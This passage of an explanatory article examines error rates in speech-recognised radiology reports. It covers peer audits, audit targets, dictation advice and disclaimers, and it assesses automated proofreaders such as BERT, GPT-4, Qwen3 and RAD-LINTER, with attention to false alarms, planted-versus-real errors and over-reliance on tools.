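The percentages for the two dangerous kinds of error represent few reports. About 11 earlier reports and 8 new ones had an omission that changed the meaning, and about 12 earlier reports and 5 new ones had contradictory leftover text. These decreases were statistically significant, and readers are least able to correct these kinds of error. But the earlier reports had also used templates, so the study shows that a carefully written template is safer than a careless one and provides little evidence about how either compares with free dictation.

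According to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, 37% of the structured reports still contained errors, though about half of the errors were minor slips of grammar or punctuation, and nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report. That rate would mean about 258 nonsense errors in the structured reports, but only about 167 of those reports had any error other than grammar. Some reports could have contained several nonsense errors, but 0.4 may be a misprint.

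### Feedback from colleagues

Six senior chest radiologists at the University of Chicago began grading one another's reports in September 2010. Each month a colleague read 20 X-ray reports and five CT reports by each radiologist, without seeing the scans, and deducted points for grammar, typing and wrong words. The group discussed the results every two months. The average score was 86% at the start, 92% after the first meeting and 94% at the next two, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

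More careful proofreading may have taken longer at first. The average time to finalise a report rose from 6 hours 15 minutes in November to 7 hours 21 minutes in December, though holidays and a conference also reduced staffing. By April it was 6 hours 29 minutes, and the scores had stayed high. The researchers did not count errors that changed a report's meaning, so the gain could be mostly better punctuation.

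*The Effect of an Electronic Peer-Review Auditing System* (Chung, MacMahon and colleagues, 2016) examines a later, mandatory programme at the same hospital. Anonymous colleagues in the same specialty graded ten of each radiologist's reports every month. Over nine months, the share graded "good" rose from just over 85% to more than 91%, and the share graded "poor" fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, according to Radiology Business' *Can mandatory peer review or new VR software improve the quality*.

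Chung's team doubted that radiologists had improved merely because they knew they were being monitored, since the improvement lasted nine months. That reasoning is weak, because the monitoring lasted just as long. Whether monitoring explains the improvement hardly matters to a department that intends to keep auditing. A more worrying possibility is that the graders might have become more lenient, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison group.

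The hospital then installed a new version of its recogniser, which it expected to be more accurate. Seven months later, colleagues graded 90.3% of reports "good", compared with 91.5% before, which was not a significant difference. Chung's team thought that thorough proofreading had already removed most of the errors that better software could have prevented. The result is some evidence against the view that new software will solve the problem, but it comes from a single upgrade about a decade ago.

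Feedback also reduced corrections at the Medical University of South Carolina. From April 2017, trainees were told whenever one of their signed reports needed a formal correction, and received monthly figures comparing them with their peers. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2018) reports that the share of reports needing correction fell from 0.56% to 0.40%. Most of these corrections were not for speech-recognition errors. The programme targeted the "technique" section, which describes how staff performed the scan. A template filled in this section automatically, and could record the wrong number of views or omit the contrast agent if a trainee opened the report before the scan had finished.

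Error rates also fell during a long-running audit at the Mayo Clinic, but Ringler and colleagues say only that regular feedback "may" reduce errors. All these programmes compared a department with its own past, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Still, the results agree, and the Chicago chest radiologists ran their programme in ordinary section meetings.

### Audit targets

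The Royal College of Radiologists sets a target of fewer than 5% of reports with any error and none with a major one. Its audit guide suggests checking 50 consecutive reports from each user, which takes about an hour. Researchers from Aberdeen wrote the guide, and their own hospital's error rate of 4.8% was just inside the target.

An audit of 50 reports can identify a very careless radiologist but can't reliably judge a borderline one. A radiologist passes if at most two of the 50 reports contain errors. Someone with a true error rate of 4% meets the standard but would fail about one audit in three by chance. Someone with a true rate of 10% would pass about one in nine. Ronald Dolin, who audited Thomas Jefferson University Hospital, proposed only five to ten reports per radiologist, according to AuntMinnie. A sample of that size may show which mistakes are common in a department, but it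 is far too small to compare individual radiologists.

The College defines a major error as one that makes the report nonsensical. Like Mayo's definition of a material error, this excludes most errors that drop the word "no", so a department could meet the target of zero major errors while signing reports that state the opposite of what its radiologists said. In its guide, the College does not ask auditors to listen to recordings.

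The Joint Commission advises hospitals to have a transcriptionist check a random 1% of speech-recognition documents, preferably before they enter the patient's record. As a starting point, it suggests spending 3% of the department's budget on quality checks. A 1% sample can't protect many patients directly. If 2,000 of a department's 100,000 annual reports contained a clinically significant error, the transcriptionist would see about 20 of them. The check is still useful if its results change how radiologists dictate and proofread the other 99%.

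Patient Safety Solutions suggests an easier way to find errors that matter. Cancer teams already reread reports alongside the scans at their weekly meetings, so they can record text errors and consider how each might have affected the patient. Quint's Michigan audit worked this way, but its sample over-represented complicated cases.

### Dictation habits

Advice on avoiding errors is plentiful, but most of it rests on experience.

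| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dictate somewhere quiet | Aberdeen found more errors in noisy, busy areas (Patient Safety Solutions) |
| Use stored phrases ("macros") for common statements | Aberdeen linked them to fewer errors (Patient Safety Solutions) |
| Use a better microphone | No significant effect at Mayo (Ringler and colleagues) |
| Train the software on your own voice | Radiologists in Cork thought it helped (AuntMinnieEurope) |
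| Train "no tumour" as a single phrase | *Write First Time* cites no test |
| Describe normal findings positively | *Write First Time* cites no test |

Even the Aberdeen results are associations. Busy areas have more noise and more work, and either could cause errors.

Training a recogniser on "no tumour" as a single phrase makes sense because it gives the recogniser more sound to identify than "no" alone. The benefit would depend on the product, since not every recogniser learns phrases this way.

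*Write First Time* also recommends "normal diameter" in place of "not dilated". If the recogniser drops "not", the report describes a dilated vessel and still reads naturally. The radiologist may notice a dropped "normal", because "diameter" alone looks incomplete. However, the recogniser could confuse "a normal" with "abnormal", which sounds nearly identical. Radiologists could easily test the advice by dictating the same findings in both forms and counting the errors that survive editing.

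*Write First Time* recommends that proofreaders deliberately check sides, measurements, units and negatives instead of skimming the whole text. Small errors in these can do the most damage, but the guide gives no figures on whether these checks catch more errors than ordinary rereading.

### Disclaimers and the duty to proofread

Some doctors add a standard warning to their reports. Journal of AHIMA's *Shortcomings in Speech-Recognition Technology* quotes a typical version, in which the doctor blames the software for errors of grammar and similar-sounding words and asks readers to "please disregard these errors". Like the disclaimer that the Joint Commission quotes, this warning doesn't help readers catch a plausible error. It could even do harm if it led doctors to dismiss surprising but correct sentences as software errors.

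Disclaimers probably don't protect the doctor either. A Pittsburgh health-care law firm told enquirers that disclaimers were more likely to increase the risk of liability. The journal does not give the firm's reasoning, but a disclaimer does show that the doctor knew the text might be wrong and signed it anyway. A Medicare contractor similarly said that doctors remain responsible for everything in their reports. Both statements are opinions, and the journal cites no court decision about a disclaimer.

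Professional bodies likewise place responsibility on the person who signs. The Royal College of Radiologists tells users to review reports carefully before finalising them, and *Write First Time*, written for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand, calls proofreading "crucial". The Joint Commission says a transcriptionist or the author should always edit the text, but it labels this advice as information, not a standard.

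The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* covers how radiologists in the United States should report results. An earlier version says that communication should be timely and should minimise the risk of errors. It also quotes the view that standards from specialty organisations are "useful in determining the duty owed" to a patient, but says that the College's own standards do not establish the legal standard of care. A patient's lawyer could therefore cite the document against a radiologist who signed a report without reading it, but would still have to show that a competent radiologist would have read the report and that the error caused the injury.

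## Whether software can find the errors

Automated proofreaders find most errors that look wrong or contradict another part of the report, but some of these programs raise many false alarms for each real error when used on ordinary reports. A program that uses only the text can't detect a missing "no" if the sentence still fits the rest of the report. Checking the text against the recording or the image could reveal some of these errors, but the evidence for image checks is still limited.

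### How automated proofreaders work

An early method counted how often words occur together. Voll, Atkins and Forster used it on radiology dictation in 2008, as Chaudhari and colleagues note. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pleural" appears in 10% of the sentences in an archive and "infusion" in 0.1%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of sentences, or 100 per million. If they appear together in only two per million, that is a good reason for a program to flag "pleural infusion". These counts are less useful for finding missing words, because the words that remain may often occur together.

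Chaudhari's team used BERT, a language model that learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained a medical version on 114,008 radiology reports, then on sentences from those reports in which a program had made errors. The program inserted words, deleted words or replaced words with similar-sounding ones, changing 7.4% of all words to match the error rate in the unedited drafts Li Zhou studied. BERT learned to label each word as normal, inserted, substituted or next to a deletion.

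The researchers measured how well the model ranked wrong words above correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 on artificial errors and 0.88 on real errors that radiologists had noticed while dictating. It recognised 69 of the 92 sentences with real errors.

Large language models such as GPT-4 can proofread reports without special training. The user supplies a report and a list of error types, and the model returns suspicious passages, often with reasons. Roman Gertz and colleagues inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, compared with averages of 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior radiologists and trainees. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, compared with 25.1 seconds and $0.42 for the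 fastest human reader, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real speech-recognition errors in the 3,233 CT and MRI reports that Deepgram cites. For clinically significant errors, GPT-4 had a recall of 100% (the share of real errors it flagged) and a precision of 76.9% (the share of its flags that were real errors), according to *RadCLARE*. Recall was measured only against errors that radiologists had marked in the reports, so if they and GPT-4 both overlooked a missing "no", the recall would still be 100%.

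### Why false alarms can outnumber real errors

A tool that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms, because most reports contain no serious error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports have one. A tool with 90% recall flags 18 of them. If it also flags 10% of the other 980 reports, it adds 98 false alarms. Its precision is 18 / (18 + 98), or about 16%, so a radiologist has to check about six flagged reports to find one real error.

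In general:

Precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reports with a serious error, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct reports that the tool flags. The table gives the precision of a tool with 90% recall.

| Reports with a serious error | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
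| 2% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Finding all 20 errors would raise the tool's precision only to 17%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The bottom row resembles Gertz's test, in which half the reports contained errors. Even if most of a tool's alarms are correct in such a test, most could be false in a hospital.

In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) tested several models on reports of cancer scans. They altered the conclusions of 8,500 of the 11,500 test reports to contradict the findings. A small model trained on such reports found 94.7% of the altered ones and flagged 5.8% of the correct ones, so its precision in the test was 98%. If only 2% of reports contained an error, the formula gives a precision of about 25%.

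Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) saw this drop in practice in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. GPT-4 detected 84% to 89% of the errors they had inserted into head CT reports, depending on the type of error. In 10,000 unaltered reports, it found 96 real errors with a precision of only 5%, though about 14% of the false alarms were potentially useful.

Chaudhari's model had a similar problem with sentences from signed reports. It flagged 28 of the 34 faulty sentences, but also 207 of the 1,728 correct ones, so only about one in eight flagged sentences contained an error. It wrongly flagged "Soft tissues unremarkable", which is normal wording in a report. The model had been trained on many reports that included the word "are".

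### Attempts to reduce false alarms

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, divided proofreading into three steps:

1. A small, cheap model extracts the findings and impression and discards everything else, such as headers and the patient's history.
2. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, lists possible errors.
3. The same strong model re-examines each possible error and rejects any that is not clearly wrong.

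They tested the method on 1,000 American reports, split equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Doctors checked every report that the software flagged.

| Method | Reports flagged | Real errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 192 | 12 | 6% |
| Extraction, then detection | 164 | 13 | 8% |
| All three steps | 88 | 14 | 16% |

The three-step method cut the checking by more than half without losing any of the known errors. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If checking a flagged report takes one minute, finding each real error costs about $77 with the one-step method and $30 with the three-step method, including the charge for the models.

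The single-step method often misinterpreted the layout of reports. For example, it treated two legitimate dates for earlier scans as a contradiction. Extraction removed these false alarms, and the final step removed others caused by mistakes about anatomy. In one report, the radiologist saw no masses in the pelvic soft tissues but found cancer in the pelvic bones. The first two methods flagged this as a contradiction, and the third correctly accepted it.

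The 14 errors are a minimum, so the method's recall can't be calculated from them. The collection also excluded reports that doctors had already marked as erroneous, which made errors rarer and precision lower. According to the preprint, Kim and colleagues counted typing errors as false alarms, along with any suspected error they would have needed the image to confirm. The true precision is therefore probably above 16%, but they considered even the improved method too prone to false alarms for a busy department. With a cheaper model in place of o3, precision fell to 8%.

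Another approach is to accept a flagged error only if two models agree on it. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, first trained Meta's Llama-3 on chest X-ray reports into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. After training, Llama-3 found 76% of transcription errors, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion", up from 17%. GPT-4, without this training, found 39%. The trained model still missed nearly a third of the negation errors.

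The team then ran both models on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports and kept the 606 in which both had found the same type of error. In the sample of 200 flagged reports described earlier, both radiologists confirmed 99 errors, and at least one confirmed 163. Precision is therefore 50% if both radiologists must confirm an error, or 82% if one is enough. Requiring the two models to agree lowers recall. If each model independently found 70% of the errors, they would agree on only 49%.

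A newer model can also filter out an older program's false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial program for finding left/right errors. Only 36% of the 898 reports it flagged contained one. ATARI, a prototype that uses generative AI, classified 97.4% of reports correctly from their text, apparently the same reports. This result doesn't show how many errors the older program had missed.

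### Results from Chinese hospitals

The largest test produced much higher precision. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, researchers in Kunming compared five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 reports. They chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the most accurate and ran it on all 95,582 reports in the collection, where it had 99% recall and 90% precision. Since 4.6% of the reports contained errors, this implies false alarms on about 0.5% of the correct reports, compared with about 18% for the single-step method in the American test.

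The studies defined errors differently, which explains part of this gap. The Kunming researchers counted typing mistakes, misnumbered conclusions and ambiguous punctuation as errors. Flagging a misspelling was therefore correct in their study but would have counted as a false alarm in the three-step study. Qwen3's precision was 75% for contradictions between the findings and the conclusion.

In the study, Qwen3 was 96% accurate on the first 10,000 reports but 99% accurate on the full collection from which they came, a difference that is hard to explain. An accuracy of 96% is also less impressive than it sounds. Because 95.4% of the reports in the full collection had no error, a program that flagged nothing would have been 95.4% accurate on that collection.

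Results at a second hospital were good but somewhat worse, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct reports that the tool does not flag. If both were 94% and errors were as common as at the first hospital, precision would be about 43%.

The Kunming team also compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 faulty reports. The model identified and correctly categorised 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, while the radiologists took about a minute. The radiologists may have noticed more errors than these percentages indicate, since an error counted only if they also chose the right category.

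In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real errors from a Wenzhou hospital's records of corrections its staff made to reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors and GPT-4 found 65%. The researchers excluded every report whose error could be verified only by looking at the image again. This and other exclusions left 1,363 of the original 4,480 reports. DeepSeek-R1 had helped find errors for the answer key, which may have favoured it, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions.

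On a separate set of 200 reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors, about as many as the radiologists, who averaged 78% to 80%. It also flagged 3% of correct reports, compared with 0% to 1% for the radiologists. At those rates, if 2% of reports contained an error, about 36% of DeepSeek-R1's flags would be correct.

How users instruct a model can matter as much as which model they use. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of the errors in a demanding test when given no examples and 84.4% when given a few. Radiology trainees found just over half.

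RadCLARE, a proofreading program, has been in routine use at Union Hospital in Wuhan since July 2023. It combines a BERT model with rules about which terms belong together. Its developers trained it on 1.4 million reports, using a dictionary of Chinese words that sound alike to create errors. For example, it can recognize that "left lung business" should refer to the upper lobe, because the Chinese words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound nearly the same. After a doctor submits a report, RadCLARE checks it within seconds and opens a pop-up window if it finds a possible error.

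Radiologists identified 506 errors in 1,000 reports from before RadCLARE was introduced. RadCLARE found 437 of them and raised 58 false alarms, for a recall of 86% and a precision of 88%. Its recall was lowest for left/right errors, at 77%. In a survey, 44 of the 46 radiologists who used it were satisfied.

The reported fall in the hospital's error rate, from 4.19% to 0.85%, is weaker evidence. The hospital could not check more than a million reports by hand, so the counts evidently come from RadCLARE. If doctors correct what the program flags, it will find fewer errors afterwards. The fall therefore shows that doctors acted on the alerts, but not whether the errors the program misses became rarer.

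The baseline count is also much lower than expected from the sample of 1,000. RadCLARE found 437 errors in that sample. At the same rate, it would have found about 250,000 in the 571,264 baseline reports, but the published counts add up to fewer than 27,000. The sample may have had unusually many errors, in which case precision on ordinary reports would be lower than 88%.

The table compares results on reports that researchers had not altered.

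| System and study | Reports | Precision | What counted as a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Kim and colleagues) | 10,000 head CT reports | 5% | Errors of interpretation or fact |
| BERT (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 1,762 sentences from signed reports | 12% | Any error a medical trainee noticed |
| o3, three steps (Kim and colleagues) | 1,000 reports of four types | 16% | Clear errors of meaning, not typing errors |
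| Llama-3 and GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | 200 flagged chest X-ray reports | 50% to 82% | Confirmed by both radiologists, or by at least one |
| BERT with rules (*RadCLARE*) | 1,000 Chinese reports | 88% | Spelling, side, unit and similar errors |
| Qwen3 (*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*) | 95,582 Chinese reports | 90% | Any error in the text, including punctuation |

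Precision tends to be higher in studies that count trivial errors, partly because there are more errors to find. That can't fully explain the difference, since Chaudhari's trainee also marked any error and precision was only 12%. Better models and differences between Chinese and English reports probably contribute too. A hospital would have to test proofreading software on its own reports to know how many false alarms to expect.

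### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Researchers plant errors in reports because real ones are rare and finding them means reading many reports. But a planted error often leaves a clue that a real one would not. Warr's team changed only the conclusion of each report and left the findings intact, so that every error could be detected from the text. A speech recogniser can change the only sentence that mentions a finding, and the rest of the report may then contain no clue to the error.

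Artificial errors can also have a recognisable style. Warr's small model was trained and tested on errors from the same generator. With 15 million parameters, it reached a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. The best general model, which had 70 billion parameters but no such training, reached 84.0%. When the researchers trained the large model on the same task, it also reached 94.4%. This suggests that training matters more than size, but the small model's advantage could shrink on real errors that don't resemble the artificial ones.

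The errors may also be mislabelled. When Sun's team checked a sample of the errors that GPT-4 had inserted, only 30 of the 48 "negation errors" fitted the description. In most of the others, GPT-4 had left something out of the impression instead of contradicting the findings.

Reports written for a test are also tidier than ordinary ones. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, put 397 errors into 100 such reports and left 20 correct. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors. Four models each checked the 20 correct reports and raised one false alarm in total across the 80 checks. However, three readers had already removed any stray errors from those reports, and the researchers did not count suggestions for improvement as false alarms. One such suggestion, to change a kidney stone's size from millimetres to centimetres, would still interrupt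 a radiologist.

In a rough comparison across a few studies, models did better on planted errors than on real ones. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of the errors planted in English reports but 83% of the real errors in the Wenzhou validation set. GPT-4 found 83% in both Gertz's and Salam's tests with planted errors, but 65% of Wenzhou's real ones. The difference in language could explain some of the gap. Chaudhari's comparison avoids that problem because all the sentences were in English and came from San Francisco hospitals. The model's score for missing words fell from 0.94 on artificial errors to 0.61 on real dictation, although the real set contained only ten such errors.

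Planted errors can also be hard to detect if experts design them to require medical knowledge. For *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026), Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The table gives GPT-4.1's results.

| Type of error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
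|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side or body part | 82% | 49% | 79% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46% | 34% | 48% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | 89% | 71% | 75% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 72% | 80% | 85% |

The models missed most of the impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which a radiologist would spot at once. Human readers and software may therefore miss different errors, which is a reason to use both. The researchers gave the models only basic instructions, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a newer model given examples might do better. They tested only faulty reports, so the results don't show how many false alarms the models would raise.

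### Errors that leave no clue in the text

Radiologists in San Francisco noticed 92 faulty sentences while dictating. Ten of these were still grammatically and medically correct, so no reader could have identified the error from the sentence alone. Chaudhari and colleagues say that a missing "no" is generally impossible to detect this way.

A tool that checks the whole report is more likely to catch an error if the radiologist mentioned the finding twice. One real report in the three-step study listed "Bilateral pleural effusions" in the findings, but the impression ruled them out. A dropped "no" could have caused this, and it would have been undetectable from the report if the impression had not mentioned effusions. Software that writes the impression from the dictated findings could repeat the error there, which would remove the contradiction.

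This limit also affects the tests. Radiologists in Kunming created the answer key from the text alone, and the Wenzhou researchers excluded errors that required another look at the image. A recall of 99% or 89% therefore covers only errors that a careful reader could find in the text. Neither test measured how often the recogniser dropped a "no" without leaving a contradiction.

### Checking the recording, the image and earlier reports

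The recogniser has information that a text proofreader lacks. If its scores for "low signal" and "no signal" are close, it could highlight the word for the radiologist to check. A second recogniser could also transcribe the same recording, and the software could flag any important word that differs between the two transcripts.

Such a confidence score can mislead when context outweighs sound. In the worked example of "effusion" and "infusion", a recogniser with the radiology language model would be 99.7% confident in "effusion", even if the radiologist had said "infusion". Checking the sound score separately would reveal the conflict, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a radiologist slurred "effusion" and the recogniser still got the word right.

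Software needs the image or other information about the patient to catch a radiologist's own slip of "left" for "right". Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, built a checker called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier that recognises abnormalities first scores a chest X-ray for nine findings, and a small language model then compares the scores with the report. If the speech recogniser drops the "no" from "no effusion", the report says there is an effusion but the classifier gives effusion a low score, so RAD-LINTER should flag the disagreement.

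Cheng's team first planted errors in the text, but a model given only the report did well, so the test did not show whether a checker used the image scores. So they left the reports unchanged and created conflicts by pairing them with scores from other patients' X-rays. Each test group combined two reports with two sets of scores, so that two pairs agreed and two conflicted. A checker that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. RAD-LINTER was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations.

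The 98.5% measures how well RAD-LINTER compares the report with the scores, not how often it finds a mistake in a real report. The classifier can also be wrong about the image. Suppose each of the nine scores has a 1% chance of wrongly contradicting a correct report. If these mistakes were independent, at least one would occur in 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%, of correct reports, which would be enough to bring back the base-rate problem. The method also can't detect a confusion of left and right, because a single score for "effusion" doesn't record which side the fluid is on.

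Adding the image raised ATARI's accuracy at detecting left/right errors from 97.4% to 98.3%, or about eight more of the 898 reports. The gain was probably small because the commercial program had selected these reports from their text, so most of them already contained a clue in the wording. Images should help more with reports that contain no clue, but this test did not include such reports. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for checking reports against three-dimensional scans, extends this kind of testing beyond plain X-rays.

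Other records could expose errors more easily. If last month's report described a nodule in the right lung and today's puts it in the left, a program could prompt the radiologist to confirm the side. Chaudhari's team notes that their model lacked information such as earlier reports and the patient's record. They also cite a 2015 study by Minn, Zandieh and Filice that used image metadata, the information stored with a scan. Metadata could show that a report describes the left knee when the scan is of the right. Earlier reports are less useful for catching a lost "no", because a patient who had no pneumothorax last week may have one today.

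### Wrong corrections

Finding an error is easier than working out what the radiologist said. In a test with artificial errors, Chaudhari's correction model ranked the right word first 45.6% of the time and in its top three 55.9% of the time. Newer models do much better. A senior radiologist in Wenzhou judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections and 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to be accurate.

Even at 95%, one correction in 20 is wrong, and a wrong correction can be more dangerous than the original error. A proofreader might suggest "appears normal" for the breathing tube that "appears no" in a Tygerberg report, although the radiologist had said "appears low". A doctor who would have questioned "appears no" would have no reason to question "appears normal". RadCLARE leaves the doctor to make the changes it suggests, which reduces this danger only if the doctor thinks about each suggestion before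 accepting it.

### Privacy and speed

To use many of the strongest models, a hospital has to send its reports to an outside company's computers. Salam and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle and recommend open models, which hospitals can run themselves. The best open model they tested, Llama 3, found 79% of the planted errors, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Smaller specialised models may avoid this trade-off. RAD-LINTER's language model fits on one consumer graphics card, and Warr's is about a hundredth of that size.

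Hospitals can instead remove personal details before sending a report. The Kunming researchers did this, but they removed each patient's age and sex along with the name. Without knowing the patient's sex, a proofreader can't tell that a description of a prostate is in a woman's report unless the text contains another clue.

Speed matters if the check happens before the radiologist signs the report. In Wenzhou, DeepSeek-R1 took about 49 seconds per report on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 8. A radiologist might tolerate an eight-second wait but probably not 49 seconds after every X-ray. A hospital could run the slower model after the radiologist signs, but a doctor might then act on the report before anyone corrected it.

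### Relying on the tool

Radiologists who see frequent false alarms can learn to dismiss every alert, including the correct ones. Kim's team warns of this "alert fatigue" and notes that checking the alarms can add to the workload the tool is meant to reduce. But when a proofreading tool raises few false alarms, radiologists may trust it and read their own text less carefully.

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 nonsense errors and 10 plausible ones (these numbers are invented). Radiologists working alone catch 90 of the nonsense errors and 6 of the plausible ones, so 14 errors remain. The department then installs proofreading software that catches 90% of the nonsense errors that radiologists miss but none of the plausible ones. If radiologists become less careful and catch only 80 nonsense errors and 4 plausible ones, the software removes 18 of the 20 remaining nonsense errors. The total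 number of errors left falls from 14 to 8, but the number of plausible errors left rises from 4 to 6.

| Errors left in signed reports | Nonsense | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Less careful radiologists with the proofreader | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The total falls by almost half, but the number of plausible errors rises from 4 to 6. An audit based only on the text would probably show a clear improvement. To detect the rise in plausible errors, the department would have to take samples of signed reports from before and after it installed the tool and compare them with the recordings.
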